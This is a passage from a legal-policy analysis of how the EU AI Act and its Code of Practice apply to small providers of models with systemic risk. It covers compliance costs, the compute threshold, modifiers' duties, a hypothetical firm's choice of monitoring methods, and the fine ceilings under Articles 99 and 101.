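The case for excusing smaller providers is that some costs hardly depend on a company's size. If adequate monitoring of a model sold through an API takes six people and costs EUR 900,000 a year, that is 3% of turnover for a company that takes in EUR 30 million and 0.009% for one that takes in EUR 10 billion. The larger company also has lawyers who can deal with the AI Office and engineers who already know how to build the tools. If only large companies can afford to comply, the rules protect them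 from smaller competitors.

The strength of this argument depends on how much of the cost is fixed. A provider has to design classifiers and learn what a biological or cyber threat looks like whether its model has ten thousand users or a hundred million, but reviewing flagged conversations costs less when there are fewer of them. Having few users can also mean less risk, since the Code lists the number of users among its possible sources of systemic risk. A small company whose model has few users can therefore get some relief without an exemption, but it would lose that relief if the model became popular.

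On balance, the Code is right not to exempt small companies, because an exemption would not reduce the risk. It would be better to help them with the fixed costs. The AI Office could, for instance, share descriptions of known attacks or pay for evaluators' computing time. The Code promises no such help, so for now the objection about cost is largely unanswered.

### Whether the category has any members

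A company gets these concessions only if it is small and has a model with systemic risk, which may sound like a contradiction. Training with more than 10^25 operations is expensive, but a rough calculation suggests that it is not out of reach. Assume a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for EUR 2 an hour:

- 10^25 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds.
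- 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 6.9 million chip-hours.
- 6.9 million × EUR 2 = about EUR 14 million.

This leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which could cost more than the training run. Still, a start-up with 150 employees and enough venture capital could pay for it. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to, unless the Commission raises the threshold by delegated act under Article 51(3).

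Mistral AI is the obvious European candidate, but it may already be too big. It raised EUR 1.7 billion in September 2025, so its balance sheet is almost certainly above the SMC limit. To qualify, it would therefore need fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of no more than EUR 150 million, and a company that raises that much money is planning to exceed both limits. Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs have also signed the Code, but they may not have a model with systemic risk. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of such models, and comparing it with the companies' accounts would show which providers belong to the category.

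A small company could also become the provider of such a model by modifying someone else's, if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Under the same assumptions, that much computation would cost a little under EUR 5 million for a model originally trained with 10^25 operations. A company that heavily retrained a downloadable model for chemistry could therefore have all four duties in Article 55 without having the staff who built the original and know its weaknesses.

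Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification. That works well for documentation, because the company can describe what it changed and refer to the original documents for the rest, but it is a poor fit for monitoring. If someone uses the chemistry model to plan an attack, the model's ability to help may come partly from the original training and partly from the modifier's, and the modifier can't monitor one part without the other.

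The modifier has two advantages under the Code. It may be able to treat the original model as its safe reference model, since the Code assumes that a signatory knows a model well enough if the signatory has the parameters and the other information needed for a full assessment. That wouldn't help with the risk of chemical weapons if the retraining made the model better at chemistry. Signatories also recognise in recital (e) that cooperation with "downstream modifiers" is important and may involve agreements to share information. A modifier could ask the original provider which attacks it has seen, but the recital doesn't oblige the provider to answer.

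### How a 200-person firm might choose its methods

A hypothetical firm has 200 employees, a turnover of EUR 30 million and, after a funding round, a balance sheet total of EUR 90 million. It is an SME because its turnover is under the limit, even though its balance sheet total is not. It has signed the Code and offers a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations through an API and a chatbot. The model is very good at programming and unremarkable at most other things.

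The firm goes through the eleven listed methods. The costs in the table are rough judgements about staff time and would differ between companies.

| Method | Cost for this firm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback, reporting channels and incident forms | Low to set up, but someone has to read the messages | Use all three, through a single web form |
| Searching forums, code repositories and known malware | Low to moderate: one analyst for part of the week | Use, with a focus on cyberattacks |
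| Supporting outside research | Low: mostly free use of the model | Use, alongside the access for evaluators |
| Bug bounty | Moderate: rewards can be capped, but engineers must check each report | Start with a three-month trial |
| Analysing logs and breaches of the use restrictions | High: classifiers, engineers, reviewers and data protection advice | Use, with close review of programming requests |
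| Monitoring hidden chains of thought | High alone, moderate once the log analysis exists | Use for flagged accounts only |
| Frequent dialogue with affected groups | Moderate: mainly senior staff time | Replace with quarterly calls to large customers |
| Community evaluations and a public leaderboard | High to build and keep honest | Reject |

Log analysis is the method the firm most needs to keep, although dropping it would save the most money. The firm serves the model itself, the main danger is misuse that nobody will report, and large competitors analyse their traffic. The Code's definition of "appropriate" doesn't mention cost. The firm could reduce the cost of the analysis by buying a classifier, or developing one with two other small providers, instead of building its own. It could also run a cheap filter over all traffic and send only the suspicious 0.5% to a more expensive model.

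The firm must also monitor the model in its chatbot and give independent evaluators free access. A request to the AI Office makes most sense here. The firm could ask for help finding evaluators who understand cyberattacks, or covering the computing costs of their tests. If the Office declines, the firm still needs an adequate number of evaluators, and the text doesn't tie that number to company size.

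Its records don't have to be long. Five or six pages could cover:

- a sentence or two on each of the eleven methods, with the reason for using or rejecting it;
- how the firm chose the filter's threshold, and what a test on known attacks showed that it missed;
- who reads the results, and who can restrict the model on a Saturday night;
- the request to the AI Office and its reply; and
- a date for reviewing the choices, such as six months later or when the number of users doubles.

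The reasons matter more than the length. "A leaderboard would measure general ability, which our own tests already cover" is a good reason because it addresses the purpose of the monitoring. "We can't afford to analyse logs" is a poor reason by itself. A firm can sensibly use cost to choose between two methods that would produce the same findings, and it should record that this is how it used cost.

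If the firm grows to 260 employees the following year, it becomes an SMC and keeps every concession in the Code. At 750 employees it would lose them, including the option of asking for help with monitoring. It would need fuller Model Reports and a more elaborate division of responsibilities, but Measure 3.5 would require the same monitoring.

### Fines for small model providers

Article 99 of the Act sets the fines for companies that sell or use AI systems. For most infringements the maximum is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for SMEs, whichever is lower). The 2026 amendment extended the SME rule to SMCs, except for fines over practices that the Act bans outright.

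Article 101, which covers model providers, uses the same two figures but has no rule for small companies, so the maximum fine is always the higher amount.

| Turnover | Article 99 ceiling for an SME or SMC | Article 101 ceiling | Article 101 ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 30 million | EUR 0.9 million | EUR 15 million | 50% |
| EUR 100 million | EUR 3 million | EUR 15 million | 15% |
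| EUR 200 million | EUR 6 million | EUR 15 million | 7.5% |
| EUR 500 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million | 3% |

One company could face both ceilings on fines. Suppose the 200-person firm also sells a recruitment tool built on its own model. Once the high-risk rules apply to such tools, the firm will need a monitoring system for the tool under Article 72, and the AI Office will supervise both the tool and the model. The new Article 75c applies the ceilings in Article 99 to the tool, so the firm would risk a fine of up to EUR 0.9 million for having no monitoring system for it. The firm would also risk up to EUR 15 million if it monitored the model so badly that it infringed Article 55.

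This may be deliberate, since legislators amended Article 99 in 2026 to add SMCs but left Article 101 unchanged. A low ceiling would also be a weak deterrent for models with systemic risk. If monitoring cost EUR 900,000 a year and the maximum fine were the same, a company that skipped monitoring for two years would save more than it could be fined. But it is just as possible that nobody thought much about small model providers, because there were so few of them.

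A small provider's best protection is the requirement that fines be proportionate. Article 99 lists a company's size, turnover and market share among the factors for setting fines, but Article 101 does not. The firm could argue that a fine of half its annual turnover would be disproportionate unless the infringement was very serious, and the Court of Justice could reduce the fine. But this argument concerns only the amount of a particular fine, and the firm would have to make it after the Commission had found an infringement.
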